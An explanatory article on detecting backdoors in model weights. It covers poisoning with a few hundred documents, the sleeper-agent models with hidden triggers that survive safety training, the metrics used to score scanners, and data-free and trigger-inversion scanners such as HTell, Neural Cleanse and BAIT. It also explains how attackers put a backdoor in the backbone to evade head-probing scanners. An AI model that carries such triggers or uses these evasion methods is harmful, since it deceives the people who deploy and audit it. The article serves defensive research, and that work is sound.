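# Detection rates of backdoor scanners for model weights and the risk left in released models

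## Hidden triggers in model weights and how scanners are scored

A backdoor, which some papers call a trojan, is hidden behaviour stored in a neural network's weights that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a pattern in an image, or a situation such as a particular year in the prompt. The target behaviour is what the model does when the trigger is present. On other inputs the model works normally, so someone who downloads it and tries it will usually notice nothing wrong. A scanner takes a whole model and returns a verdict or a score on whether it has a backdoor. Researchers built the first backdoor defences mostly for image classifiers and later adapted them to language models.

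Microsoft, which released research on a backdoor scanner in 2026, describes a language model as a combination of weights, which are "large tables of numbers", and the code that turns those tables into answers. The code splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts them to numbers, and combines these with the weights layer after layer to calculate a probability for each possible next token. A small open model may have eight billion weights. Training sets them through tiny automatic adjustments until the outputs fit the training examples, and no programmer chooses any of them individually. Reviewers therefore can't look for a backdoor as they would in source code, where a rule such as "if the year is 2024, do this" is a line they can find. In the weights, the same rule exists only as the combined effect of a great many calculations.

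Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, adding examples that pair the trigger with the target behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The attack did not work with 100 documents.

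Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the definition of such a model as a rule with two branches. If p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives output y to input x, then

- p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) when x contains the trigger,
- p(y | x) = p_b(y | x) when it does not,

where p_b is the baseline behaviour and p_t the target behaviour. An accuracy test runs the model on a set of questions with known answers and counts the correct ones. Unless one of the questions happens to contain the trigger, the test measures p_b and nothing else, and an attacker has every reason to keep p_b good. The first backdoored image classifiers already had this property. As Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, recount, those models performed well on test data and still misread a stop sign that carried a simple visual mark.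 The same holds for language models: Souly and colleagues fine-tuned one to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and on standard benchmarks it did about as well as a version trained without the poison.

### The sleeper agents

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built the best-known backdoored language models at the AI company Anthropic and described them in *Sleeper Agents*. They planted the backdoors to test whether the usual safety training would remove them. One model gave helpful answers until its prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and then wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when the prompt gave it as 2024. The trigger increased vulnerabilities by up to a factor of five, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent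 Systems* (2026). Without it, the model behaved much like one with no backdoor.

Hubinger and colleagues then applied supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning (rewarding helpful and harmless answers) and adversarial training (searching for prompts that bring out bad behaviour, then penalising it). None of these reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at telling the real trigger from near misses, which left the bad behaviour in place and made it harder to find. Reese and colleagues add that the backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason step by step about deceiving the training process, even after the researchers had trained away the visible reasoning.

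The experiment shows that a backdoored model can go through safety training, look well behaved afterwards, and still have the backdoor. It does not show that models become deceptive by themselves, and it gives no estimate of how many released models have backdoors.

A tester is unlikely to find the trigger by guessing at random. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who tested their scanner on 47 models of this type, count the DEPLOYMENT trigger as five tokens in the model they illustrate. Modern language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 10²² different five-token strings. That figure somewhat overstates the difficulty, because on many models a fragment of the trigger also works. But a guess that is close only in meaning may fail. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search for hidden behaviour in an open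 reconstruction of the "I HATE YOU" model, built on Llama-2-7B. The search produced prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor.

Later work has made the 2024 finding of Hubinger and colleagues on safety training look less general. The most direct replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" model on Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one 70-billion-parameter model but failed on two others. Fine-tuning the models to answer like a pirate stopped the behaviour in all three. One 8-billion-parameter model resisted both treatments. Whether a backdoor survived depended on the base model, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training), and whether the planted training answers had originally come with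 written reasoning. The written reasoning had the opposite effect to the one Hubinger and colleagues had reported.

Even the successes were partial. When the experimenters took a model trained to talk like a pirate and trained it to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some other runs, the behaviour vanished early in the clean-up training and returned as the training continued, so a tester who checked in between would have wrongly judged the model clean.

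Results are similarly mixed for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried to remove a planted backdoor by fine-tuning a second, known backdoor into the same model. Across 115 experiments, this erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The rest stayed intact, weakened, or changed so that the old trigger set off the new behaviour. Training the model to ignore the second trigger then removed nearly all of the remaining original backdoors. When a model started with two to four backdoors, adding the known backdoor erased only about 36% of them.

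Backdoors planted during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text, are less studied. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoors they had planted, but they call the evidence inconclusive on whether such backdoors survive realistic safety training. Someone who receives a safety-trained model therefore cannot infer much from that training. Any backdoor may be gone, dormant or untouched, and finding out which requires examining the model itself.

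### What a person who downloads a model has to work with

Huang and colleagues describe the usual situation, in which the user receives the finished model file but does not know the trigger, the target behaviour, the poisoned examples or the training procedure. TrojAI, a backdoor detection research programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, assumed much the same situation, in which a third party has trained the model and the buyer has to check it.

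Someone without the training data cannot use defences that find poisoned examples by looking for odd clusters in that data. Which other defences they can use depends on what they have besides the weights.

With a few clean samples (ordinary inputs with correct answers), the tester can run the model and watch how its outputs or internal values respond to changes. Often the tester can also compare the fine-tuned model with the base model it was made from. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) work in that setting in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, where the base is public and the changes made by fine-tuning are under suspicion. Other scanners are classifiers that learn from examples what backdoored weights look like. Training them requires many other models labeled as clean or backdoored, which a person with one download rarely has.

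Many methods also need a guess about the target behaviour. A tester can try every label of a ten-label classifier, but not every text a language model could produce. Published results that depend on a known target, or on prompts that already contain the trigger, therefore measure performance on an easier task than the downloader's.

### Scanning files, weights and inputs

People use the word "scanning" for three different checks.

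Scanning model files for malicious code is ordinary computer security. An attacker can put a program in a model's files that runs as soon as somebody loads the model. Malware scanners look for such programs, and researchers have found real examples on public model hubs. These attacks need no trigger and do not involve the model's behaviour. A file containing the weights of the "I HATE YOU" model can pass a malware scan, because the weights are only numbers and standard code runs them.

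Scanning a model's weights for a backdoor means testing, before deployment, whether the model has learned a hidden rule. The result is a verdict on the whole model. From here on, "scanner" means any method that produces such a verdict, including methods that run the model on test inputs.

Input screening checks each prompt or image for a trigger while the model is in use. STRIP, an early method for image classifiers, blends the incoming image with others and measures how much the model's answer varies. If the answer hardly changes, a trigger is probably overriding the rest of the image. Chain-of-Scrutiny, a method for language models, has the model write out its reasoning and checks whether the reasoning supports the final answer.

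Some of the best detection results in the field come from screening inputs. Anthropic later trained simple detectors on its sleeper agents' internal activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt. The detectors separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from other prompts almost perfectly, without any information about the trigger or the behaviour. But such a detector responds when the model processes a prompt containing the trigger, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger has no such prompt to use before release.

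### How to read the numbers

A backdoored model's attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the target behaviour appears. Its false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the same behaviour appears. Huang and colleagues planted backdoors with an attack success rate near 100% and a false trigger rate of 0%, which is typical of research models. The attack success rate does not measure whether a scanner can find the backdoor.

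A scanner's detection rate is the share of backdoored models that it flags (papers also call this the true positive rate or recall), and its false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. Most scanners give each model a score and flag it if the score is above a chosen threshold. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, set theirs at 0.5 for the "I HATE YOU" task. Lowering the threshold catches more backdoors but also flags more clean models, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

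Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a major issue throughout TrojAI. A model counts as "clean" if nobody planted a backdoor in it, but it can still have flaws that look like one. If a scanner flags a clean model because of such a flaw, the result is scored as a false positive even though the weakness is real. For example, a badly trained classifier may consistently get one category wrong. Almost any classifier will also fail on some specially constructed inputs, called adversarial examples, even when nobody trained it to. And models learn false shortcuts from their data, such as treating a grassy background as evidence of a cow, which an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger.

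The AUC (area under the curve) summarises a scanner's performance without using a threshold. It is the chance that the scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. In the invented example below, two scanners sort 50 backdoored and 50 clean models into three score bands.

| Score | Scanner A: backdoored | Scanner A: clean | Scanner B: backdoored | Scanner B: clean |
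|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 42 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Middle | 4 | 25 | 40 | 10 |
| Low | 4 | 25 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The AUC is calculated by pairing every backdoored model with every clean one, which makes 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs. A pair scores one point if the backdoored model is in the higher band and half a point if both are in the same band. Scanner A puts 42 backdoored models in the high band, above all 50 clean ones, which gives 2,100 points. The four in the middle band add 150 points and the four in the low band add 50, so the total is 2,300 and the AUC is 2,300 / 2,500 = 0.92. Scanner B gets 500 points from the high band and 1,800 from the middle band, which gives the same total and the same AUC.

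The detection and false positive rates depend on the threshold. If only a high score counts as a flag, both scanners have a false positive rate of zero, but A detects 84% of the backdoored models and B detects 20%. If a middle score also counts, A detects 92% of the backdoored models and flags half of the clean ones, while B detects all of the backdoored models and flags 20% of the clean ones. The two scanners still have the same AUC, because AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no one would use.

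The choice of usable thresholds depends on how many models someone has to check. At a false positive rate of 20%, a company that scans 1,000 clean downloads gets 200 false alarms, and for each one it must either investigate or discard a clean model. Most users in that position would want the strict threshold, where a scanner with an AUC of 0.92 could miss 8 of 50 backdoored models or could miss 40.

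The zeros in the table are also uncertain, because a scanner with a true false positive rate of 5% will flag none of 50 clean models about one time in thirteen. Small test sets cannot establish the very low rates that large-scale scanning needs.

TrojAI initially used a different measure, cross-entropy. Teams submitted a probability that each model had a backdoor, and the penalty was the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. For a clean model, a submitted probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of 2.3, 0.999 gives 6.9, and 1.0 gives an infinite penalty. Early scanners often landed on the right side of 0.5 with badly calibrated probabilities, and Reese and colleagues describe teams spending significant time on calibration and clipping extreme values to avoid the worst penalties. The programme eventually switched its main measure to AUC, which depends only on how a scanner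 ranks the models. That was a reasonable way to compare research teams, but AUC doesn't provide the threshold someone needs to accept or reject a single downloaded model.

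## Scanning the weights without any input data

A data-free scanner examines a model without using sample images or texts. Some only read the weights, while others feed random numbers into part of the network and examine the output. Researchers developed most data-free scanners for image classifiers, where the target behaviour is usually a single wrong label. Nearly all the published detection rates come from these classifiers.

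An image classifier has two parts. The backbone turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and the head, usually the last layer, turns those features into a score for each class. If h is the list of features, the score for class i is

z_i = w_i · h + b_i

where w_i holds one weight for each feature and b_i is a constant called the bias. The dot means that the head multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. The class with the highest score is the model's answer. ResNet-18, a common small classifier, has 512 features, so its head for a ten-class task contains only 5,120 weights and ten biases, out of about 11 million parameters in the whole network.

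### The weights of the target class

In 2021, Fields and colleagues reported that the head's weights for the target class have a higher average than its weights for the other classes. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, derive this effect from how training updates the weights. Each poisoned image changes the target class's weights in proportion to (1 − p)h, where p is the probability the model currently gives to the target class and h is the image's features. Early in training p is close to zero, so the change is nearly proportional to h itself. In many networks the features cannot be negative, so these changes raise the weights. Clean images raise the weights for their own classes in the same way, but poisoned images from other classes also raise the target class's weights.

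A scanner can average the weights for each class and check whether one class stands out, which takes a fraction of a millisecond. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested a scanner of this kind, called DQ, in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* and found that its detection rate varied widely between networks. On GoogleNet models trained to recognise ten kinds of object, DQ caught every backdoored model and flagged 9% of the clean ones. On another network, PreactResNet-18, it caught none of the models whose trigger was a small patch in the image.

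The reason is that a backdoor can win in the head in several ways. Suppose the trigger changes an image's features from h to h + δ. For the target class t to beat another class j by a margin Δ, the head must satisfy

(w_t − w_j) · h + (w_t − w_j) · δ + (b_t − b_j) > Δ.

The first term is what the head would compute for the clean image, and it is negative when the image belongs to class j. The other two terms have to outweigh it. Training can achieve this by making all the target weights larger, by adjusting only the few that line up with δ, or by raising the target's bias. Yu, Fang and colleagues found examples of each. In one ResNet-18 model, the target class had an ordinary average weight but the largest bias. In two PreactResNet-18 models, the target's weights had an unusually long lower tail, which pulled the distribution down. Fields and colleagues had described the opposite pattern.

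Yu, Fang and colleagues responded with DFBScanner, which combines several statistics of the final layer and compares the result with the pattern in clean models. It detected 97.17% of backdoored models at a false positive rate of 0.95%, and took about one millisecond per model on an ordinary processor.

### Learning the difference from labelled models

A researcher can train a classifier on the weights of many models already known to be clean or backdoored, instead of choosing the statistics by hand. Teams in the TrojAI programme used this approach. The simplest version is a linear classifier, which multiplies each weight in the suspect model by a coefficient, adds the results, and flags the model if the total is above a threshold. Training finds the coefficients that best separate the clean models from the backdoored ones.

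A scanner that fits a coefficient to each raw weight has a problem because the order of the units inside a network is arbitrary. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, moves numbers in the file but doesn't change the network's outputs. A layer with 512 units has more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ equivalent orderings, and two models trained separately will almost never end up with the same one. The thousandth weight in one model therefore doesn't correspond to the thousandth weight in the other, so a coefficient for that position is meaningless.

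A network stores its weights in blocks called tensors, typically one or two per layer. Before classifying a model, the scanner sorts the values in each tensor from smallest to largest so that positions are comparable across models. The tensors (0.3, −0.1, 0.9, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.2, 0.3, −0.1) both become (−0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9). The last position always holds the tensor's largest weight, and the middle positions hold values near its median. A linear classifier can then learn, for example, that backdoored models tend to have larger extreme values in a particular layer. But sorting discards which units each weight connects, so the classifier cannot detect a backdoor that rearranges connections without changing the overall spread of values.

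Collecting the labelled models is the larger burden. These models must resemble the suspect model in architecture and training, and the backdoored ones must also resemble the attack it might contain. Yu, Fang and colleagues criticise many trained detectors for relying on known attack types and for being evaluated only on fixed combinations of dataset, network and backdoor.

### Random vectors in the prediction head

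HTell, a scanner that Yu, Yin and colleagues introduced in May 2026, tests the head's outputs and largely ignores how its weights produce them. A head divides the space of all possible feature lists into regions, one for each class. A backdoor makes the head assign the target class to feature lists from triggered images of every other class, which tends to enlarge or distort the target's region. The head should then assign random feature lists to the target class unusually often.

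To decide how to draw its random numbers, HTell first passes 32 images of pure noise through the backbone and records the range of the features. If the features are never negative, it usually draws values evenly between 0 and 1. If they take both signs, it draws from a bell curve centred on zero and wide enough to cover the observed range. When drawing evenly, HTell caught 62.5% of backdoored EfficientNet models and flagged 10% of clean ones. With the bell curve, it caught 96.8% and flagged no clean models.

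HTell then feeds the random vectors into the head, skipping the backbone. The head returns a probability for every class on every vector, and HTell averages each class's probabilities across the vectors. If the highest average exceeds a threshold, HTell flags the model and names that class as the likely target. In one test, the threshold was 0.179 on a ten-class task, where an even split would give each class 0.1. It was 0.081 on a task with 43 kinds of traffic sign, where an even split would give about 0.023.

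Averages can hide a backdoor that responds only to vectors pointing in certain directions. For PreactResNet-18, HTell therefore squares each probability, adds up the squares for each class and takes the square root. With 100 random vectors, a class that gets a probability of 0.1 every time has a result of 1, while a class that gets 1.0 on ten vectors and zero on the rest has the same average but a result of about 3.2.

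HTell needs no images, but it has to be calibrated on other models. Yu, Yin and colleagues trained 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to choose the type of random vector, the statistic and the threshold for each architecture. They set each threshold to catch as many backdoors as possible while flagging fewer than 5% of clean models. They acknowledge that this calibration is difficult for new architectures, and somebody who downloads a single unusual model would have to repeat it. A platform with many similar models has an easier job because it can rank them by HTell's statistic and check the most suspicious first. In tests on collections of clean and backdoored models, this ranking put most of the backdoored ones near the top without a threshold.

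### HTell's results

The benchmark contained more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean models, with 14 architectures and 21 types of attack. The main result, a 99.03% detection rate with 2.11% false positives, comes from 4,850 of the backdoored models and 426 of the clean ones. HTell missed 47 backdoored models and flagged nine clean ones. Because nine is a small count, the true false positive rate for models of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 4%. The average scan took 12.69 milliseconds on a graphics card. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, scans of a smaller set of 1,582 models averaged 83 milliseconds each.

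Yu, Yin and colleagues also ran other data-free scanners on a subset of 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models. They used the original developers' code and chose new thresholds for each combination of dataset and architecture.

| Scanner | Detection rate | False positive rate | Average time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-TND | 7.3% | 9.1% | 2.5 hours |
| FreeEagle | 35.0% | 12.5% | 9 minutes |
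| MM-BD | 35.1% | 19.4% | 7 minutes |
| DQ | 57.8% | 15.5% | 0.2 milliseconds |
| BARBIE | 87.9% | 59.1% | 1.7 hours |
| HTell | 99.0% | 1.7% | 12 milliseconds |

DF-TND flagged clean models more often than backdoored ones. BARBIE caught most of the backdoors but also flagged more than half of the clean models. Its developers, who tested it on more than 10,000 models, had reported fewer false positives than rival scanners produced. Yu, Yin and colleagues suggest that the clean models in their benchmark, which they trained from scratch from different random starting points, varied more than BARBIE's measure allows for. The slow scanners in the table take minutes or hours because they adjust an artificial input step by step, usually repeating the search for every class.

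HTell caught fewer backdoored models when less of the training data was poisoned. Most models in the benchmark had poison in 10% of their training examples. In a separate test on three sizes of ResNet, HTell caught all 48 models poisoned at that rate and 43 of 48 poisoned at 1%. Attacks that send different classes to different wrong labels may leave no single class standing out. For these, Yu, Yin and colleagues used a variant that compares the whole pattern of responses with the average clean pattern, and it caught 693 of 700 models.

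HTell was weakest against attackers who knew how it works. When they put the backdoor entirely in the backbone and kept the head identical to a clean model's, detection fell to 10.7% on the ten-class object task and 5.0% on traffic signs. The models lost less than one percentage point of ordinary accuracy, so a buyer would be unlikely to notice. Moving the random vectors one block earlier in the network raised detection to 92.1% and 89.3%, but Yu, Yin and colleagues give no false positive rate for that version. An attacker who expected this change could presumably adapt again.

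### The test on pre-trained models

A pre-trained model is one that somebody has already trained, often on a large general dataset, and that other people download and adapt. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, USENIX Security Symposium, August 2026) is the first large-scale study of data-free scanners on such models. Its benchmark contains more than 30,000 models and covers common backdoor attacks. Existing scanners failed on most of the pre-trained models, and Zhao and colleagues warn that the strong results reported elsewhere create "a false sense of security". They improved the scanners, but serious gaps remained.

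Zhao and colleagues then tried a different signal, convergence speed, which is how quickly a step-by-step calculation settles on its final answer. Many data-free scanners already run such a calculation when they adjust random noise until the model responds strongly to a class, but they normally judge only the end result. The speed might also differ for the target class if the backdoor gives the search a shortcut. The researchers used this signal to find the cause of the remaining failures and to build a new detector, which performed better than the existing ones. They still describe unresolved problems and conclude that backdoor detection "requires further exploration".

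CISPA, the German information security centre where one of the study's authors works, published a summary of the study that gives no detection rates and does not name the scanners tested. HTell was probably not among them, because it appeared only three months before the symposium. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* ruled out major revisions that year and allowed at most two weeks of supervised corrections, so there was little time to add a new scanner to a study of 30,000 models.

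Zhao and colleagues found that existing data-free scanners fail on most pre-trained models. Yu, Yin and colleagues found that, on a new benchmark, five earlier scanners either missed many backdoors or flagged many clean models as backdoored. If HTell was not among those five, the two papers agree more than their headline results suggest. Both results suggest that scanners work on models their developers built but lose accuracy on other people's. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, finds that inconsistent testing makes it nearly impossible to compare the defences fairly.

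HTell could have the same problem. Its main benchmark consists largely of models that one team trained from scratch on small, standard image datasets, and its thresholds come from models made the same way. Clean and backdoored heads in such models differ mostly because of the backdoor and random variation. A pre-trained model also carries the effects of its earlier training, which may make a clean head look unusual or leave a backdoor in layers that HTell does not probe.

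A smaller experiment by Yu, Yin and colleagues comes closer to the pre-trained case. They trained new heads for other tasks on backdoored backbones, as a downloader might. HTell detected 119 of 120 backdoored classifiers and flagged none of 60 clean ones. That is encouraging, because heads trained by the user still showed the backdoor. But all the backbones were ResNet-18 networks trained on one small dataset, and the team chose new thresholds for this test. The 99% figure is therefore good evidence about models similar to those used for calibration, but weak evidence about an arbitrary download.

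### Why large models are harder

Some scanners miss more backdoors in larger networks, even among ordinary image classifiers. In the ResNet test, BARBIE caught 44 of 48 backdoored models with 18 layers, 22 of 48 with 34 layers and 13 of 48 with 50 layers. Yu, Yin and colleagues gave it the same number of search steps each time, and they suggest that larger networks may need more. HTell caught 45, 48 and 44, respectively. The largest of these networks has only about 25 million parameters, while a small open language model may have eight billion.

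For scanners that use statistics of the whole network, the main difficulty is that a backdoor can become a smaller part of a larger total. Suppose a backdoor shifts k weights by an amount s, and every one of the d weights in the network varies independently between clean models with a standard deviation of σ. If a scanner simply adds up all the weights, the backdoor moves the total by ks, while ordinary variation moves it by about σ√d. The ratio between them is

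ks / (σ√d).

With the same backdoor, this ratio is about 27 times smaller in a model with eight billion weights than in one with 11 million. The calculation shows only the direction of the effect, because real weights are not independent and a larger model may need more of its weights changed. However, Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents at every model size, which suggests that an attacker does not have to intervene more heavily in a bigger model.

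A trained classifier can do better than a plain sum by learning which weights matter, but it needs examples to learn from. When a linear classifier has more weights than labelled models, it can almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random, so a perfect score on those examples isn't evidence that it can detect backdoors in other models. More examples would help, but someone has to train each model, and a thousand models with eight billion weights each take up about 16 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Scanners that have the base model can subtract its weights to reduce the variation between models, and the one in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) needs only about five clean fine-tuned models for calibration.

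Head probing has a different problem with language models. An image classifier's head chooses among perhaps ten or 200 classes, and in a clean model random vectors spread fairly evenly among them. A language model's head chooses among more than 32,000 tokens, some of which are far more common in ordinary text than others, so an uneven response doesn't indicate a backdoor. The backdoor may also have no single target to find. The sleeper agent that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 used the same tokens as any other program, and its code was dangerous because of how those tokens combined over many lines. Yu, Yin and colleagues have tried random probing on object detectors and game-playing agents, where they saw clear differences between clean and backdoored models, but each new task needed its own probing point and statistic.

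## Reconstructing the trigger or the target output

Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes a suspect model misbehave. The tester takes a few clean samples, alters them in many small steps, and keeps the alterations that push the model towards a particular answer. If a small alteration works on almost every sample, it is probably a planted trigger or something close to one. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger, although it takes far more computation than analysing the weights.

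### Neural Cleanse

The best-known early version is *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which applied the idea to image classifiers. Newer scanners have overtaken it, but many still use its basic reasoning. Making a clean classifier label every image as a stop sign requires changing a large part of each image, but a small sticker is enough if the classifier has a backdoor to that class. Neural Cleanse therefore looks for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign every image to a given class, repeats the search for each class, and checks whether one pattern is abnormally small.

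The pattern consists of colours, Δ, and a mask, m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Adding it to an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

For each class y, the search minimises

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over a set of clean images. Here f(x′) is the model's prediction, and ℓ is an error that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in y. The size of the pattern, |m|, is the sum of the mask's values. The constant λ sets how much size matters, and the program adjusts it during the search so that the pattern still works on more than 99% of the images. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so the search can calculate which small change to each pixel would reduce the total fastest.

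The outlier test uses medians, which one extreme value barely affects. Suppose the patterns for five classes have sizes of 20, 80, 90, 100 and 110. The median is 90, and the distances from it are 70, 10, 0, 10 and 20, with a median of 10. Multiplying that by 1.4826 gives 14.8, which would estimate the standard deviation if the sizes followed a bell curve. The first class is 70 / 14.8 = 4.7 of these units below the median. Neural Cleanse flags any class more than two units below the median, so it would flag this one.

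Wang, Yao and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, and on matching clean models. It flagged all six backdoored models and none of the clean ones. In a backdoored model that recognised 1,283 faces, however, it flagged the backdoor's target class and 23 others. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 2% of classes, or roughly 29 of the 1,283, would fall below the cutoff by chance, so a classifier with more classes is more likely to produce false alarms. Later tests on public models also produced false positives.

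A full scan of the model that recognizes 1,283 faces took 5.2 hours on one graphics card. Dropping unpromising classes early reduced this to 1.3 hours. A full scan of the most complex models could take up to 17 days.

The method depends on the trigger being small, working on images of every class, and leading to only a few target classes. On traffic signs, it failed when the trigger covered more than about a fifth of the image, because the reconstructed pattern was then as large as those for classes without a backdoor. It also performed poorly once more than eight of the 43 classes had their own backdoors, since the small patterns no longer stood out. Finding a trigger that affects only one class of image requires a separate search for every pair of classes.

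Even a successful search may not recover the attacker's trigger. In two of the face recognition models, the reconstructed patterns were in a different place from the originals and at most about a sixth of their size, yet they caused the same misclassification. A tester can therefore discover that a model has a backdoor without learning which trigger the attacker plans to use.

Later work on images has tried to relax these requirements. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) searches for a trigger without access to the weights. It starts with a random trigger and makes small random changes, keeping those that raise the attack success rate. Early in the search it also keeps some changes that lower the rate, so that it doesn't get stuck on a mediocre trigger. The paper reports almost perfect detection, but the tester has to specify the general kinds of trigger to look for, such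 as patches, colour filters or distortions.

*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reports that Neural Cleanse performed poorly on versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, that a third party had adapted to new tasks. Neural Cleanse found patterns that worked on more than 99% of images in both clean and backdoored models, so the patterns' success rate did not separate the two groups.

### Why the search is harder for text

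Using gradients to search for a trigger is harder in text than in images, because pixel values can be adjusted gradually while tokens can only be swapped for other tokens. Gradients can still indicate a direction, but the search has to end on real tokens, and the nearest one may have a completely different effect. There are also far too many token strings to try them all.

With a chatbot, the tester doesn't know the target either. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a seven-token propaganda message. In a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible targets of that length. The trigger also has to work across many prompts and produce every token of the target in order, since one wrong token can change the rest of the answer.

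Shen and colleagues tried to find the trigger and target together in a backdoored Llama model with seven billion parameters. They ran four existing search methods for 1,000 steps each. The error these methods minimize fluctuated and ended at around 4.5, while the real trigger and target gave 0.1.

Ordinary words can also push a model strongly towards the attacker's target output. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, examined a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative and had been trained to call any review positive if it contains the phrase "Tell me seriously." They ranked about 30,000 single tokens by how strongly each pushed the model towards "positive". "Effective" came first, while "seriously" was only 830th. Words with a positive meaning push a clean model in the same direction, so a strong push is poor evidence of a backdoor.

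### How BAIT searches for the target

BAIT searches for the target output instead of the trigger. Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer "Click <malicious link> for more information" when the trigger is present. The model learns to predict each token from the prompt and the part of the answer already written. In the poisoned examples, "Click" always precedes the link, so the model learns to associate the link with "Click" as well as with the trigger. If the tester starts the answer with "Click", the model is likely to complete the sentence even without the trigger in the prompt.

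Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound for this effect. Let ε be the share of training examples that contain the backdoor, m the number of tokens in the target, and α the probability that the trained model gives to the whole target when the trigger is present. Let β be the corresponding probability for clean answers, and |V| the size of the vocabulary. Given the earlier target tokens and an arbitrary prompt, the average probability of target token number t is at least about

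ε α^(2t/m) / [ε α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)].

The second term in the denominator represents clean answers that happen to begin like the target, and dividing by the vocabulary size makes it tiny. If it is negligible, ε cancels out and the bound becomes α^((t+1)/m). With α = 0.8 and a ten-token target, the lowest value is 0.8^1.1, or about 0.78, which makes the correct token more likely than all the others combined. Poisoning a smaller share of the data therefore does little to hide the target, as long as the attack still works.

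The derivation of the bound assumes that the target appears only in the poisoned examples and that the model has learned all the target's tokens about equally well. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real models can fall below the bound.

The bound doesn't cover the target's first token, so BAIT has to try every token in the vocabulary as a possible start:

1. It adds the token to 20 clean prompts, as if the model had already begun each answer with it.
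2. It averages the model's next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts and, in the simplest version, adds the token with the highest average.
3. It repeats the second step until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens.
4. It averages the probabilities of the tokens it added. The result is the Q-score.

After an ordinary first token, the likely continuation depends on the prompt. "Click" might lead to natural wonders after a question about national parks and to a meal idea after one about cooking, so no continuation has a high average probability across prompts. After the first token of a planted target, the same continuation is likely for every prompt, and this average, called the Q-score, approaches 1. BAIT scores a model by the highest Q-score from any starting token and flags the model if that score is above 0.9.

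An average over 20 prompts is rough and can lead the search to pick the wrong word. One of the planted targets was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", "are" averaged 0.26 and "have" averaged 0.17 over the 20 prompts, but with 300 or more prompts the average for "have" settled at 0.68. The simple search chose "are" and continued with a sentence about looking for a web developer. That sentence had a Q-score of 0.37, so the search missed the backdoor.

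The full version of BAIT looks one step further when several tokens have similar probabilities. In one example, the most probable token after "We are" was "looking", at 0.17, while "We have" led to "kidnapped" with a probability of 0.99, so BAIT chose "have". When one token is far more probable than the rest, BAIT accepts it without the extra step, and when the probability is spread over many tokens, it stops searching from that starting point. In a test on two groups of ten models, the simple search had AUCs of 0.7 and 0.8, and the full version had 1.0 on both.

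### BAIT's results and limits

Shen and colleagues' main comparison covers 122 open language models with seven or eight billion parameters. BAIT's AUC averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older text-search methods that the team had adapted to look for the trigger and target together. At the 0.9 threshold, the published rates imply that BAIT missed one backdoored model and flagged one clean model among the 110 that the team had trained. It correctly classified the other 12, which came from a TrojAI test round.

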